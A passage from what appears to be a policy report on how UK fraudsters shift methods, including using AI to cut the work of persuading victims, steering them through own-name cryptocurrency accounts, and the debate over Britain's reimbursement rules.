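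Changing methods also takes criminals some effort. A fake page can collect a password without any conversation, while persuading a victim to approve a payment may take hours. AI doesn't help criminals defeat a passkey, but it can reduce the work of persuading victims. That would make criminals more likely to switch methods than they were when people had to write every reply.

Payment controls have the same difficulty when a fraudster guides the victim around them. In a common form of investment fraud, the victim sends money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name, then transfers it to the fraudster. A payee-name check finds a match because the account belongs to the victim. If the bank calls, the victim may confirm that the payment is genuine. Britain's reimbursement rules generally exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

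Estimated losses through those exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The increase began well before the reimbursement rules, so displacement can't explain all of it. But most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought criminals were moving at least some of their fraud to other payment methods.

One response is to make more companies pay for the fraud that passes through them. Some interviewees argued that the British rules put too much burden on payment firms, when much of this fraud starts on online platforms and phone networks. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026.
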